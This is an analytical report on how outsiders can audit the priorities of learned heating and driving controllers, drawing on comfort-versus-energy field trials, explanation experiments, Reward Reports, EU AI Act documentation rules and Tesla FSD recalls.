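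For privacy, the explanation counts the places where the robot would be somewhat or very intrusive instead of giving a total, because an "intrusiveness score" would mean nothing to most people. Degree-hours have a similar problem, and an occupant would probably find "six evenings at two degrees too cold" easier to judge.

#### The experiment

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and excluded seven who failed checks on their answers. Each participant received a list of prices to use as their own preferences, such as $1 per second of travel. They then judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices.

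The robot had planned with the participant's prices in half of the scenarios and with different prices in the other half, where its route was not the best for that person. Each of the 16 price lists had three scenarios, making 48 questions, and each of the 99 valid participants answered three of them.

All 99 participants saw the robot's route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 of them also saw the contrastive explanations. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% interval 2.03 to 7.12).

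Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so multiplying the odds by 3.8 doesn't mean that people were right 3.8 times as often, although the paper's discussion words it that way. The published regression gives the log-odds of being right as 0.75, plus 1.34 with an explanation, minus 1.01 if the robot's prices didn't match. For a mismatched robot without an explanation, the log-odds are 0.75 − 1.01 = −0.26, a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.26), or 44%. The other figures in the table come from the same calculation. All four are for an average participant and question, and the paper doesn't report them.

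| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot used the participant's prices | 68% | 89% |
| Robot used different prices | 44% | 75% |

When the robot was mismatched, people without an explanation did no better than chance, even though they had a map and all three totals. People given an explanation were about 1.7 times as likely to spot the mismatch. The regression assumes that explanations multiply the odds equally for matched and mismatched robots. Sukkerd and colleagues found no significant departure from this, but 297 answers may be too few to detect a moderate one.

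Participants' confidence did not fall when the robot was mismatched (the difference was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 4, p = 0.89). Explanations raised confidence by 0.42, to about 3.2 for a mismatched robot, even though a quarter of the answers would still be wrong in that case. An operator therefore can't assume that occupants would feel uneasy about a controller with the wrong priorities.

#### What the robot study leaves open

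Only the explained group received the alternatives, with their gains and losses, and a statement of why the robot rejected them. A participant with a price list could have ignored the statement and worked out the answer from the numbers. The numbers alone may therefore explain most of the improvement, and a third group that saw only the alternatives would have settled this. Some of the remaining errors may also have occurred because the alternatives shown did not include the participant's best route.

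Real occupants may not know how much money a warmer evening is worth to them, and the amount may change after a cold week. By assigning preferences, Sukkerd and colleagues could tell which answers were correct, but they also removed what is probably the hardest part of the task, working out one's own preferences.

The participants were unusually experienced. Each had completed more than 50,000 online tasks with an approval rate above 97% and had passed a test on applying the prices. A tenant reading a message from the heating system would have none of this preparation.

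The planner's explanations were also based on its actual objective and an accurate model of the building, so the reasons they gave were true. A learned controller might act for no good reason, as TD3 did when it overcooled the simulated New York office in summer. A template that always refers to a trade-off would have described one that didn't exist in that office. Before producing an explanation, the software should check whether the alternative is better for every aim and, if it is, report a fault.

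### Explaining a heating controller to occupants

An auditor could adapt the robot's explanation by using controllers from a weight sweep as the alternatives. For example, if controller A from the first section behaved like controller B, it would save 1,500 kWh a year, or €375 at €0.25 per kWh, and add 750 degree-hours of discomfort. This saves 50 cents for each added degree-hour. The explanation could make the discomfort easier to imagine by describing it as 125 evenings on which the rooms are two degrees too cold for three hours, if the simulation shows that pattern.

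The explanation should also state who gains and who loses. In a rented office, the owner might keep the €375 while the tenants are cold. Each occupant should see the figures for their own room as well as the total, because the total alone could hide a case like Zone 6 in the Moroccan houses.

Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which components they would want in a reward, so that the way the reward is split matches how they think about the task. An auditor can ask occupants the same question before showing them any forecasts, then add forecasts for aims they mention that the reward omits, such as quiet.

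No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether building operators or occupants can judge a controller from an explanation of its trade-offs, although a brief search of preprints could easily have missed one. Recent work on people and heating systems mostly concerns related questions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) examines how users' technical knowledge and familiarity with AI affect their work with an energy manager based on a language model. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026) is an overview of how people interact with home heating.

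A suitable study would first measure what each participant wants, for example by asking them to choose between pairs of days with different temperatures and bills. It would then show them one controller that fits those choices and one that doesn't, with and without explanations, and record how often they can tell which is which. It could also borrow a question from *xSRL* (2024), in which participants identified the main reason for an agent's action, such as reaching its goal or avoiding a danger. For a heating controller, the options might be comfort, cost, protecting the equipment, and no good reason.

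## Measurements in occupied buildings

Weight sweeps and explanations usually rely on simulated energy use and temperatures. Logs from an occupied building contain measured values, but few learned controllers have run in homes long enough to produce useful logs. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, found only four earlier peer-reviewed field tests of RL in residential buildings, lasting 43 days in total.

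| Trial | Test days | Stated aim | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, 2016 | 3 | Use the building's own solar power | Lower peak export of solar power | Measured baseline |
| Knoxville, 2020 | 5 | Low cost | 11–21% lower cost | Simulated baseline |
| Dübendorf, 2022 | 5 | Low energy use | 27% less energy | Measured baseline |
| Dübendorf, 2025 | 30 | Comfort and low energy use | 26–32% less energy | Measured baseline |

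The last trial accounts for 30 of the 43 days and is the only one of the four whose stated aim includes comfort. Mulayim and colleagues then ran their own month-long test in a house where they had already tested MPC.

### A month in an Indiana house

The house, in West Lafayette, Indiana, dates from the 1920s and has 208 m² of floor space. It is heated by a heat pump, with electric resistance heaters as backup. The backup heaters use much more electricity to produce the same heat, so a good controller avoids them. Before the experiments, the occupants set the thermostat by hand, and the study treats this baseline as a constant 21 °C.

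Both new controllers planned 24 hours ahead and sent the thermostat a setpoint every hour. They followed the occupants' chosen schedule of 18 °C at night and 20 °C from 7 am. Engineers fitted the MPC controller's model of the house by hand. The RL controller first learned its own model and a simple internal cost function by imitating a month of the old thermostat's operation, then updated both every midnight during the trial.

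The stated objective, in dollars, was to minimise

0.80 × (highest power in the next 24 hours) + Σ [0.15 × energy + w_c × degrees from the target]

with power in kilowatts, energy in kilowatt-hours, and the sum running over the hourly steps. The discomfort price w_c is in dollars per degree-hour, counting every degree above or below the target. For RL it was fixed at $3, which is the price of 20 kWh.

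Every 12 hours, the MPC controller searched for the lowest weight on discomfort that would keep the predicted percentage of dissatisfied people (PPD) below 10% on average. It then multiplied that weight by 1.1 for the day and 0.2 for the night. Its priority is therefore better described as a comfort standard than as a fixed trade-off.

The table gives the main results. The daily energy figures come from dividing the published areas under the fitted curves by the width of the temperature range.

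| | Existing thermostat | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Heating electricity per day, same outdoor temperatures | 55.8 kWh | 44.7 kWh | 43.5 kWh |
| Saving | – | 20% | 22% |
| Heating electricity per day, same indoor–outdoor difference | 51.2 kWh | 44.7 kWh | 47.4 kWh |
| Saving | – | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Average PPD | 7.6% | 9.3% | 14.1% |
| Highest PPD | 21.8% | 24.7% | 29.2% |

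### Adjusting for weather and comfort

The thermostat and MPC alternated during the winter of 2022–23, but RL ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025, so the raw energy totals are not comparable. Mulayim and colleagues corrected for the weather by fitting a curve to each controller's daily electricity use:

E = (β₀ + β₁·T_out) / COP(T_out)

E is the day's heating electricity and T_out is the day's mean outdoor temperature. The numerator is the heat the house needs, which rises roughly in a straight line as the weather gets colder. COP, the coefficient of performance, is the heat the heat pump delivers per unit of electricity, and it depends on the outdoor temperature. Comparing the areas under the curves from −7 to 5 °C then gave the 22% and 20% savings.

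The 95% range for RL's saving is 14 to 30%, so its two-point lead over MPC could easily be due to chance. The range reflects only the uncertainty in the fitted curves. It does not account for changes in the household between 2023 and 2025, and the formula has no term for sunshine.

A controller can also save energy by keeping the house colder, because a colder house loses less heat. The second comparison removes this effect by replacing the outdoor temperature in the numerator with ΔT, the outdoor temperature minus the indoor one:

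E = (β₂ + β₃·ΔT) / COP(T_out)

Comparing days on which the controllers maintained the same temperature difference, from 14 to 26 °C, reduces RL's saving to 7.3%, with a range from −1% to about 15%, and MPC's to 12.7%. Roughly two-thirds of RL's original saving and just over a third of MPC's therefore seem to have come from a cooler house.

This adjustment gives the old thermostat full credit for warmth that nobody had asked for. The old thermostat kept the house at 21 °C all night, although the schedule for the new controllers specified 18 °C. Measured against the temperatures the occupants requested, RL's saving was probably between 7.3% and 22%.

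A better baseline would have been an ordinary thermostat programmed with the same schedule. The schedule averages 19.4 °C, about 1.6 °C below the old setting. The fitted curve implies that each degree takes about 3.4 kWh a day, so programming the thermostat alone might have saved up to about 10%. The saving could have been smaller, because the house cools slowly at night and the morning warm-up can trigger the backup heaters.

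### What the discomfort figures mean

Of the two new controllers, MPC is a fairly easy choice over RL based on the PPD figures. MPC used 1.1 kWh more a day than RL, worth about 17 cents at the local price, and lowered the average PPD by 4.7 percentage points. Moving from MPC to the old thermostat would take another 11.1 kWh a day and lower PPD by only 1.8 points. Each point of PPD reduction therefore takes about 0.24 kWh a day when moving from RL to MPC, and 6.2 kWh a day when moving from MPC to the thermostat. Given the uncertainty in the energy figures, MPC may even match or beat RL on both energy use and PPD.

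This comparison depends on where the temperature is measured. The PPD figures in the table are based on the temperature of the air returning to the heating system, which represents the whole house. Based on the temperature at the thermostat, RL's average PPD is only 10.1%. This can't be compared with MPC's 9.3%, which is based on return air, and the study gives no thermostat-based figure for MPC.

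Occupants could also fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable. They submitted three complaints during the month with RL, and Mulayim and colleagues report no complaint counts for the other controllers. The first complaint came on the second day, when the controller was still choosing low setpoints. The other two came when the setpoint and the room temperature were both 18 °C, as the schedule specified, so a log of deviations from the target would show no discomfort either time. People can be wrong about what they will find comfortable, so an auditor needs complaints as well as setpoints.

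The objective also includes a price for peak power, but the study reports no peak figure for any of the three controllers. On one cold day, the old thermostat turned on the backup heaters three times, MPC once, and RL only briefly at 9 am. This single day is weak evidence that both new controllers lowered the peak.

### A stated price that the controller did not follow

On the same cold day, the RL controller kept its daytime setpoint at 19 °C, one degree below the target. Mulayim and colleagues attribute this to the discomfort price, but the published numbers don't support that explanation. The controller used 79.4 kWh that day, worth $11.91. At $3 per degree-hour, staying one degree below the target would incur a $12 penalty in four hours, more than the entire day's heating bill, and $51 over all 17 daytime hours. Savings on the peak charge can't make up the difference either, because the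 controller would have had to cut the peak by nearly 50 kW, far more than a house's heating normally draws.

MPC used 85 kWh on a similar day with setpoints closer to the target. If MPC kept the house half a degree to one degree warmer for those 17 hours, RL saved only 0.3 to 0.7 kWh for each extra degree-hour of discomfort, compared with the stated rate of 20 kWh. One pair of days from different years can't establish the exact rate, but measurement error is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

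The more likely explanation is that the RL controller chose actions with its internal cost function rather than by optimising the stated objective directly. That function began as an imitation of the old thermostat, and the $3 price influenced only the nightly adjustments to it. The controller's internal parameters and logs show that, at least in cold weather, it didn't use a great deal of energy to protect comfort, although an auditor who read only the formula would have concluded that it would.

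### Learning while people live in the house

Because the RL controller kept learning, its priorities changed during the trial. Its internal penalty for discomfort rose over time, and the first few days were colder than later ones. A single exchange rate for the month would average over several versions of the controller. An auditor of a system that keeps learning should ask for a dated copy of its parameters from every update and estimate the rate separately for early and late periods.

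During learning, the penalty for using the heat pump fell towards zero, while the penalty for backup heat stayed much higher. The stated objective applies the same electricity price to both, so the controller learned this useful distinction partly by imitating the old thermostat, which seldom used the backup. But in its learned model of the house, sunshine cooled the rooms. Mulayim and colleagues suspect that this error reduced efficiency, though they did not test this.

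They traced several problems to the connection between the software and the heating system:

- The controller calculated how much power to use but could send only a temperature setpoint. The thermostat often reached that setpoint by its own sensor and switched off early, so actual energy use fell below the plan.
- If a command failed to reach the thermostat, the controller could still learn from the next temperature reading as if the command had worked. They recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data for training.
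- Failures of outside services or sensors interrupted the trial five times, for about seven days in total. The analysis leaves out days with less than 20 hours of operation, so the savings describe the controller when it was working.

Energy measurements also leave out the labour of setting up a controller. The researchers estimate that setting up the algorithm in another house would take about two engineer-days for RL and five for MPC, plus about four days to install sensors for either. One engineer-day could cost more than $1,000. The RL controller saved about 12 kWh a day compared with the old thermostat, worth $1.84, so the savings would take more than 540 heating days to repay one day's labour.

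Preparing an MPC controller can also cause discomfort outside the trial period, when engineers deliberately vary the temperature to collect data or occupants live with poor settings during tuning. Mulayim and colleagues point out that the comfort figures for MPC don't include this stage, whereas RL did much of its tuning during the measured month.

### Calculating an exchange rate from logs

An auditor who has energy and temperature logs for two controllers can calculate the realised exchange rate directly. Suppose that, over four weeks matched for weather, controller A uses 100 kWh less than controller B and causes 40 more degree-hours of discomfort. The rate is

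100 kWh / 40 degree-hours = 2.5 kWh per degree-hour

At €0.30 per kWh, A saves €0.75 for each degree-hour it adds compared with B. An operator who prefers A therefore values avoiding a degree-hour at no more than €0.75, provided that B was available and only these two aims matter. If the operator didn't know about B or couldn't install it, we can't infer anything about this value from the choice.

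The calculation divides one uncertain difference by another, so small errors can change the result a lot. If the saving is between 60 and 140 kWh and the extra discomfort is between 30 and 50 degree-hours, the rate is between 1.2 and 4.7 kWh per degree-hour, and the auditor should report that range.

#### Weather

In the Indiana house, one degree of outdoor temperature changes electricity use by roughly 3 kWh a day, or 84 kWh over four weeks. If the weeks with A were one degree milder than the weeks with B in a similar house, A's true saving would be only 16 kWh, and the rate would fall from 2.5 to 0.4 kWh per degree-hour. Sunshine and wind can have similar effects even when average temperatures match. Alternating the controllers at random, in blocks long enough for the building to settle, is safer than correcting for the weather afterwards.

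#### Baseline

B may also waste energy without improving anyone's comfort. Suppose it heats an empty office every weekend, and correcting its timetable would save 90 kWh. Compared with the corrected version, A saves only 10 kWh for its 40 degree-hours, or 0.25 kWh per degree-hour. Someone who accepted A when it saved 2.5 kWh per degree-hour might reject it at this lower rate.

Weak baselines are a realistic concern. In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues found that a learned controller's actions, even when averaged over a whole week, beat the normal schedule in a simulated building. They took this as a sign that the schedule was inefficient. Nagy and colleagues cite another simulation, of a medium-sized office, in which a good set of standard rules did about as well on energy as RL.

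#### Occupancy

If half the 40 degree-hours occurred while nobody was home, only 20 affected anyone, and the rate doubles to 5 kWh per degree-hour. Occupants also give off heat and open windows, so a family holiday during one controller's weeks would distort both the energy and discomfort figures. Even a simple record of when people were home would help.

#### Manual overrides

When occupants turn up the heating, the log records the resulting comfort as if the controller had provided it. Suppose that without overrides A would have saved 130 kWh and caused 100 more degree-hours than B. A's rate would then be 1.3 kWh per degree-hour, about half the 2.5 calculated from the log. The auditor should keep days with overrides in the main result, because people tend to intervene on the days when the controller serves them worst. The number and direction of overrides should be reported beside that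 result.

An override can also change the target that the auditor uses to measure discomfort. If someone in a room at 19 °C raises the target from 19 to 21 °C, the log shows two degrees of discomfort, though the room is no colder. Measuring both controllers against one fixed comfort range avoids this jump but ignores what the person has just said they want. It is best to calculate discomfort both ways and check whether the results lead to the same choice of controller.

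### Other trials in homes

In the 2025 trial in Dübendorf, Switzerland, reported savings were 26 to 32%, larger than in the Indiana study. *Fully data-driven and modular building thermal control with physically consistent modeling* (Montazeri, Remlinger and Bejar Haro, 2025) describes the system, which ran in a residential unit of a demonstration building, where ceiling panels heat the rooms. The RL agent chose a temperature change, and separate software converted this into valve openings.

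In their review of earlier trials, Mulayim and colleagues state that the Dübendorf controller achieved its savings without compromising comfort. If so, it used less energy than its baseline and kept occupants at least as comfortable, which is a better result than trading one for the other. But the trial then can't show how much of one the controller would give up for the other, because it sacrificed neither. Peak demand and running cost are not part of the controller's stated aim.

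The higher percentage doesn't mean that the Swiss controller was better, because the two trials used different heating equipment and different baselines. The range for RL in Indiana, 14 to 30%, also overlaps with the Swiss range.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* reports a more recent trial, which ran for 13 days in an occupied house in Madrid, from 24 March to 5 April 2026. It gives room temperatures, valve positions and the temperature of the heating water, but no energy figure and no comparison with another controller, so readers cannot calculate a saving or an exchange rate. Five of the paper's seven authors work for Georg Fischer, the company behind the controller, which is a further reason to want an independent baseline.

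They understandably omitted a baseline because underfloor heating responds so slowly that heat from one controller is still in the floor when the next one takes over. They state that simulation had already confirmed the savings against traditional controllers, but the paper's simulation results compare learned controllers only with each other.

The rooms often approached or exceeded the upper comfort limit. The paper attributes this to the sun, because the temperature kept rising after the valves had closed. This is plausible for a house with a large glass front in a Spanish spring, but the controller may also have contributed. Heat that entered the floor in the morning can still warm the room in the afternoon, so a controller that anticipated the sun might have closed the valves earlier. To separate the two causes, an auditor would need the valve positions for several hours before each hot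 spell.

The trial also shows that engineers can build an aim into a controller's timing instead of its reward. Frequent commands can make a heat pump's compressor start more often and wear out sooner. The reward has no term for this, but the engineers limited the controller to one decision every 30 minutes, partly to protect the compressor. Someone who read only the reward would conclude that equipment wear had been neglected. The paper doesn't report how often the compressor started, so we can't tell whether the limit worked.

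Occupants made the results harder to interpret. When the floor didn't warm up at once, they could change the setpoint repeatedly, and telling them that the floor responds slowly did not reliably prevent this. Wi-Fi commands could also fail to reach the valves, because the metal boxes that normally house valve controls weaken the signal. A valve that missed a command could stay in the wrong position until the next decision half an hour later, so logs should record the actual valve position as well as the command.

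### Offices and cooling plants

Field tests in commercial buildings go back further. Nagy and colleagues describe early work in which researchers trained an RL controller on a model of a building and then ran it in the real one. The controller found effective strategies but did not outperform some conventional methods, such as MPC.

*Controlling commercial cooling systems using reinforcement learning*, a 2022 paper from Google and DeepMind, reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two facilities. The controller had to minimise energy use while staying within operating limits, so comfort was a constraint. The savings don't measure how the controller would trade energy against comfort within those limits.

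Several later trials also measured comfort. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a four-week office trial that cut energy use by 14% and improved thermal comfort by 11%. Another trial, in a "living lab" in July and August 2023, cut energy use by 15 to 50% and improved comfort by 25%. As in Dübendorf, the learned controllers beat their baselines on both energy and comfort. A percentage improvement in comfort is hard to use without knowing whether it refers to hours out of range, degree-hours or a comfort index.

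Mulayim and colleagues also summarise a 2024 comparison by Wang and Dong in a commercial test building. A form of predictive control saved more than 50% of energy and RL saved 48%, so the type of controller mattered much less than replacing the baseline. As in the Indiana house, many of the failures came from communication errors rather than the algorithms.

### Costs beyond the building's meter

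A controller can lower one household's bill and still make the electricity grid more expensive to run. Grids need enough capacity for the hour of highest total demand, so it matters when each building uses electricity as well as how much it uses.

Such a problem could arise with a schedule like the one in Indiana, where the target rises from 18 to 20 °C at 7 am and the heat pump can draw about 4.2 kW. If 1,000 similar houses had the same schedule and all ran their heat pumps at full power to meet it, they would draw about 4.2 MW. At the RL controller's average use of 43.5 kWh a day, the same houses would draw an average of 1.8 MW. Any backup heaters that switched on would raise the peak further.

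In that house, the occupants had programmed the schedule, and the controller had learned only how to follow it. On one of the days that Mulayim and colleagues describe, the controller raised the setpoint to 19.5 °C at 6 am and to 20 °C later, which kept demand within the heat pump's capacity. The learned part therefore seems to have reduced a peak in demand that the programmed schedule created. A different learned controller could make the peak worse, for example by preheating every house just before the same price increase.

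The peak charge in the Indiana objective only partly addresses this, because it applies to the house's own highest demand, whether that occurs at 3 am or during the grid's busiest hour. A house could lower its peak by spreading its heating over the whole morning and still use more power when the grid is under the most strain.

The Leuven trial provides some direct evidence of a benefit. Its learned controller ran the cooling when the solar panels were producing power, which reduced the peak export to the grid. But the trial lasted three days in one test room, and exporting less solar power at midday is a different service from using less electricity on a winter morning.

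Single-building trials can't show whether many controllers would act at the same time. A utility could test this by assigning the learned controller to a random half of several hundred homes and comparing the two groups' combined demand during the grid's peak hours. Until then, an auditor with hourly logs from one building can at least report its average power during those hours, alongside its total energy use and degree-hours.

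## What outsiders can obtain: documents, law and recalls

A tenant or a city council usually has no access to the reward formula, the trained policy or the hourly logs. Their knowledge of a controller depends on what the developer publishes and what the law requires the developer to write down. When software causes problems on public roads, a regulator's files can provide more information.

### Reward Reports

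*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard six-section document in which a developer states what a system optimises for and records every later change.

| Section | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact |
| Optimisation intent | The aims in the reward, other quantities to monitor, and known failures |
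| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can contest a decision |
| Implementation | The reward formula and its scaling, the measurements, the algorithm and the data |
| Evaluation | Test results, and how far they apply to real use |
| System maintenance | When and why the developer will revise the report, and a dated changelog |

The second section is the most useful for finding neglected priorities. It separates performance metrics, which the developer uses in the reward or for tuning, from oversight metrics, which someone monitors but which are not in the reward. The developer also has to explain why they were left out. For example, a heating company that measured fan noise but didn't reward its controller for running quietly would have to explain why in writing.

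One of the worked examples is a hypothetical traffic controller at a motorway exit near Oakland, California. It sends acceleration advice to self-driving cars so that they smooth out stop-and-go waves. With the published constants, its reward per step is

r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1·Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

where v is the speed of the traffic in metres per second, 25 is the desired speed, and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between self-driving car i and the vehicle ahead. Anyone who reads the report can work out an exchange rate from this. Halving one car's gap from 1 second to 0.5 seconds loses 0.05 points, the same as traffic moving 0.05 m/s too slowly. The formula therefore tolerates tailgating in return for a very small gain in speed. It has no separate penalty for a crash, although a crash ends the simulation and so forfeits all later points.

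The example's changelog covers eight months. Caltrans, California's transport department, starts using the controller in January 2021 and agrees to review it with the cities of Oakland and Berkeley about every six weeks. In February, engineers lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres because the real system performed worse than the simulation predicted. In April, Caltrans reports that the controller holds back diesel vehicles near the exit. Officials start counting diesel traffic separately but leave the reward unchanged because accidents and driver complaints have not increased.

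By June, residents of neighbouring Emeryville are complaining about noise and fumes, because diesel vehicles now drive through their streets instead. Officials use the changelog to trace the cause and set up a task force to recommend changes. The formula had no term for diesel drivers or for the residents, and the first version of the report, written before the controller ran on a real road, didn't mention either group.

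Gilbert and colleagues want developers to keep revising the report after deployment, because people adapt to a controller and their adaptations change what it does. A report written before installation could hardly include those changes. For example, tenants with cold rooms might buy plug-in heaters. The thermostat would then register a warmer room, the controller would heat less, and part of the heating cost would move to the tenants' bills.

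The Oakland history is invented, so it illustrates how the document should work but isn't evidence that it works in practice. It also contains an arithmetic error. The report gives 1,800 steps for a one-hour simulation with 0.2-second steps, but the correct number is 18,000. Outsiders can catch such mistakes only when developers publish this much detail.

Two other examples describe real systems. The report on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, shows that the site gives a weight of 0.9 to the predicted rating and 0.1 to recent popularity, and that popularity didn't count before version 4.0. An outsider can see both the priorities and when they changed. The report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in August 2022, is much less detailed, even though Gilbert and colleagues corresponded with its designers. The entry on how the system measures its reward is blank, Meta had not announced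 a retraining schedule, and users could contest an answer only by voting it down and leaving feedback.

Companies show little sign of having adopted the format. In January 2026 the project's website, Reward Reports, still offered a template and a contribution guide but listed no adopters. Some developers may use the format internally without announcing it.

### What the EU's AI Act makes developers write down

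The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires similar documentation for systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex IV lists what the provider, usually the developer, must include in the technical documentation. The list includes what the system is designed to optimise for, the relevance of its different parameters, and the main design choices and the assumptions behind them.

This comes close to a legal duty to disclose the reward function, but the wording doesn't clearly require numbers. A provider might write "comfort and energy efficiency" and leave out the comfort weight and scaling factors. The trade-offs mentioned in Annex IV are those the provider made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, so the provider need not describe a trade-off between comfort and energy there.

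Article 13 covers the instructions for use given to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. They must describe the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. Article 13 doesn't repeat the requirement about optimisation, so a deployer could receive complete instructions without learning which trade-offs the controller makes.

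| Material | Who can see it under the Act |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex IV) | National authorities on request, and an outside assessor where the Act requires one |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The deployer |
| Automatic logs | Whoever controls them, and national authorities on request |
| Source code | National authorities, if documents and tests have proved insufficient |

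The table omits the people a controller affects. The Act gives individuals a right to an explanation of some decisions, but that right excludes systems in critical infrastructure, which covers heating and electricity supply. Providers register those systems nationally, not in the public part of the EU database. An employer must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, but need not say what the system optimises. Data protection law may be more useful to a tenant, because temperature and occupancy records from a single home are probably personal data that the household can request.

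#### Which controllers count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component either performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. Learned software that closes valves in a district heating network before the pressure becomes dangerous would probably qualify, and a controller for traffic signals might too. Software inside a car mostly falls under the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles, so these documentation duties don't apply to it directly.

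An ordinary room-temperature controller probably isn't high-risk. It manages heat inside one building rather than supplying it to the public, and its failure normally causes discomfort or a larger bill. Other devices, such as a boiler's safety cut-out, usually guard against physical danger. The case is less clear in a care home, where a failure during a heatwave could kill someone, though a lawyer could still argue that cooling a building is not "supply".

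AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as gas-burning appliances can. A learned flame monitor in a boiler might therefore be covered while the learned thermostat that controls when the boiler runs is not. Most of the controllers in earlier sections choose setpoints or heating power, so Annex IV would probably not apply to them even if a company sold them in the EU.

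A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Before those dates, no authority can use the Act to demand an Annex IV file for these systems. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a controller with a different comfort weight would count as a significant design change, although it could completely alter the controller's priorities.

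### A recall that turned on a full stop

Regulators can also start from a system's behaviour, without any document about its objective. In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because a test version of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software could drive them through a stop sign. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises.

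Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a "rolling stop" function. It let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Seven conditions had to hold:

- The function was enabled in the FSD profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
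- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla had introduced the function in October 2020, so it was on the road for about 15 months. Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on the recall on 20 January. A software update, sent wirelessly from early February, disabled the function.

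Tesla reported that it knew of no crashes, injuries or complaints from the field. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, nevertheless states that the company had decided a safety defect existed. NHTSA could take its position without waiting for a crash because the law already required a full stop.

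The behaviour was almost certainly programmed. Tesla describes it as a designed function with explicit conditions and a setting to turn it on, and an update could remove it alone. Some of the conditions depend on detecting cars and pedestrians, which developers normally use trained networks to do, so learned software may have helped to decide when the rule applied. Tesla's report doesn't specify whether it did, or whether the car's movement through the junction was learned. The recall is therefore good evidence that outsiders can find and reverse a priority in driving software, but it doesn't show whether they could do the same for one learned in training.

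The public record also can't show how much safety the function gave up to save time. The report estimates that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, meaning that all of them had the function installed. It doesn't give the number of drivers who enabled the function, the number of stop signs the cars rolled through or the time saved by doing so.

Heating has fewer clear legal limits than driving. Where the law sets a minimum temperature for rented homes, a tenant with a thermometer can show a breach without knowing anything about the controller's reward. Above that minimum, whether a room is too cold is a question of priorities, and the law has no rule as clear as a stop sign to settle it.

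A second recall a year later covered more of the software's behaviour. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) records that NHTSA had identified concerns in four road environments and asked for a recall, and that Tesla proposed software improvements in response. Fortune (2023) reported that the recall covered 362,758 cars and gave examples of the behaviour, such as driving straight on from a turn-only lane and not always following speed limits. Tesla could not fix such varied behaviour by disabling a single function, so an outsider would have to test the updated cars to know whether the remedy worked.

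### Red lights and speed profiles

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, and 23 injuries. The most common reports describe cars entering junctions against a red light or moving into oncoming lanes. Several incidents occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested the problem was repeatable.

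An outsider who sees a car run a red light can't tell whether it misread the signal or read it correctly and drove on anyway. Only the second would suggest that the software gives the signal too little weight.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) makes eleven requests to Tesla. For each crash, Tesla must provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and shows what the software perceived, whether that was accurate, and what it planned to do. NHTSA also asked for all related tests, with their metrics and pass criteria, and for every relevant software change and the reason for it. If Tesla fails to answer fully, it faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

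None of the eleven requests mentions a training objective, a reward or a speed profile. Tesla might include them in its answer to the broad request for the system's "theory of operation" and design, but it could reasonably leave them out. NHTSA's main concern also differs from an auditor's. A human driver is responsible for supervising FSD, so the agency is examining whether drivers get enough warning to intervene. Tesla's original deadline was 19 January 2026, and Ott, in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reported an extension to 23 February. Coverage of the agency's work in October 2026 mentioned the inquiry but no outcome.

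Speed profiles relate more directly to priorities, because the driver selects one by name. In October 2025, Tesla added a profile called "Mad Max". The release note, quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, describes higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the existing "Hurry" profile. NHTSA said it was seeking information from Tesla and that the driver remained fully responsible, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025).

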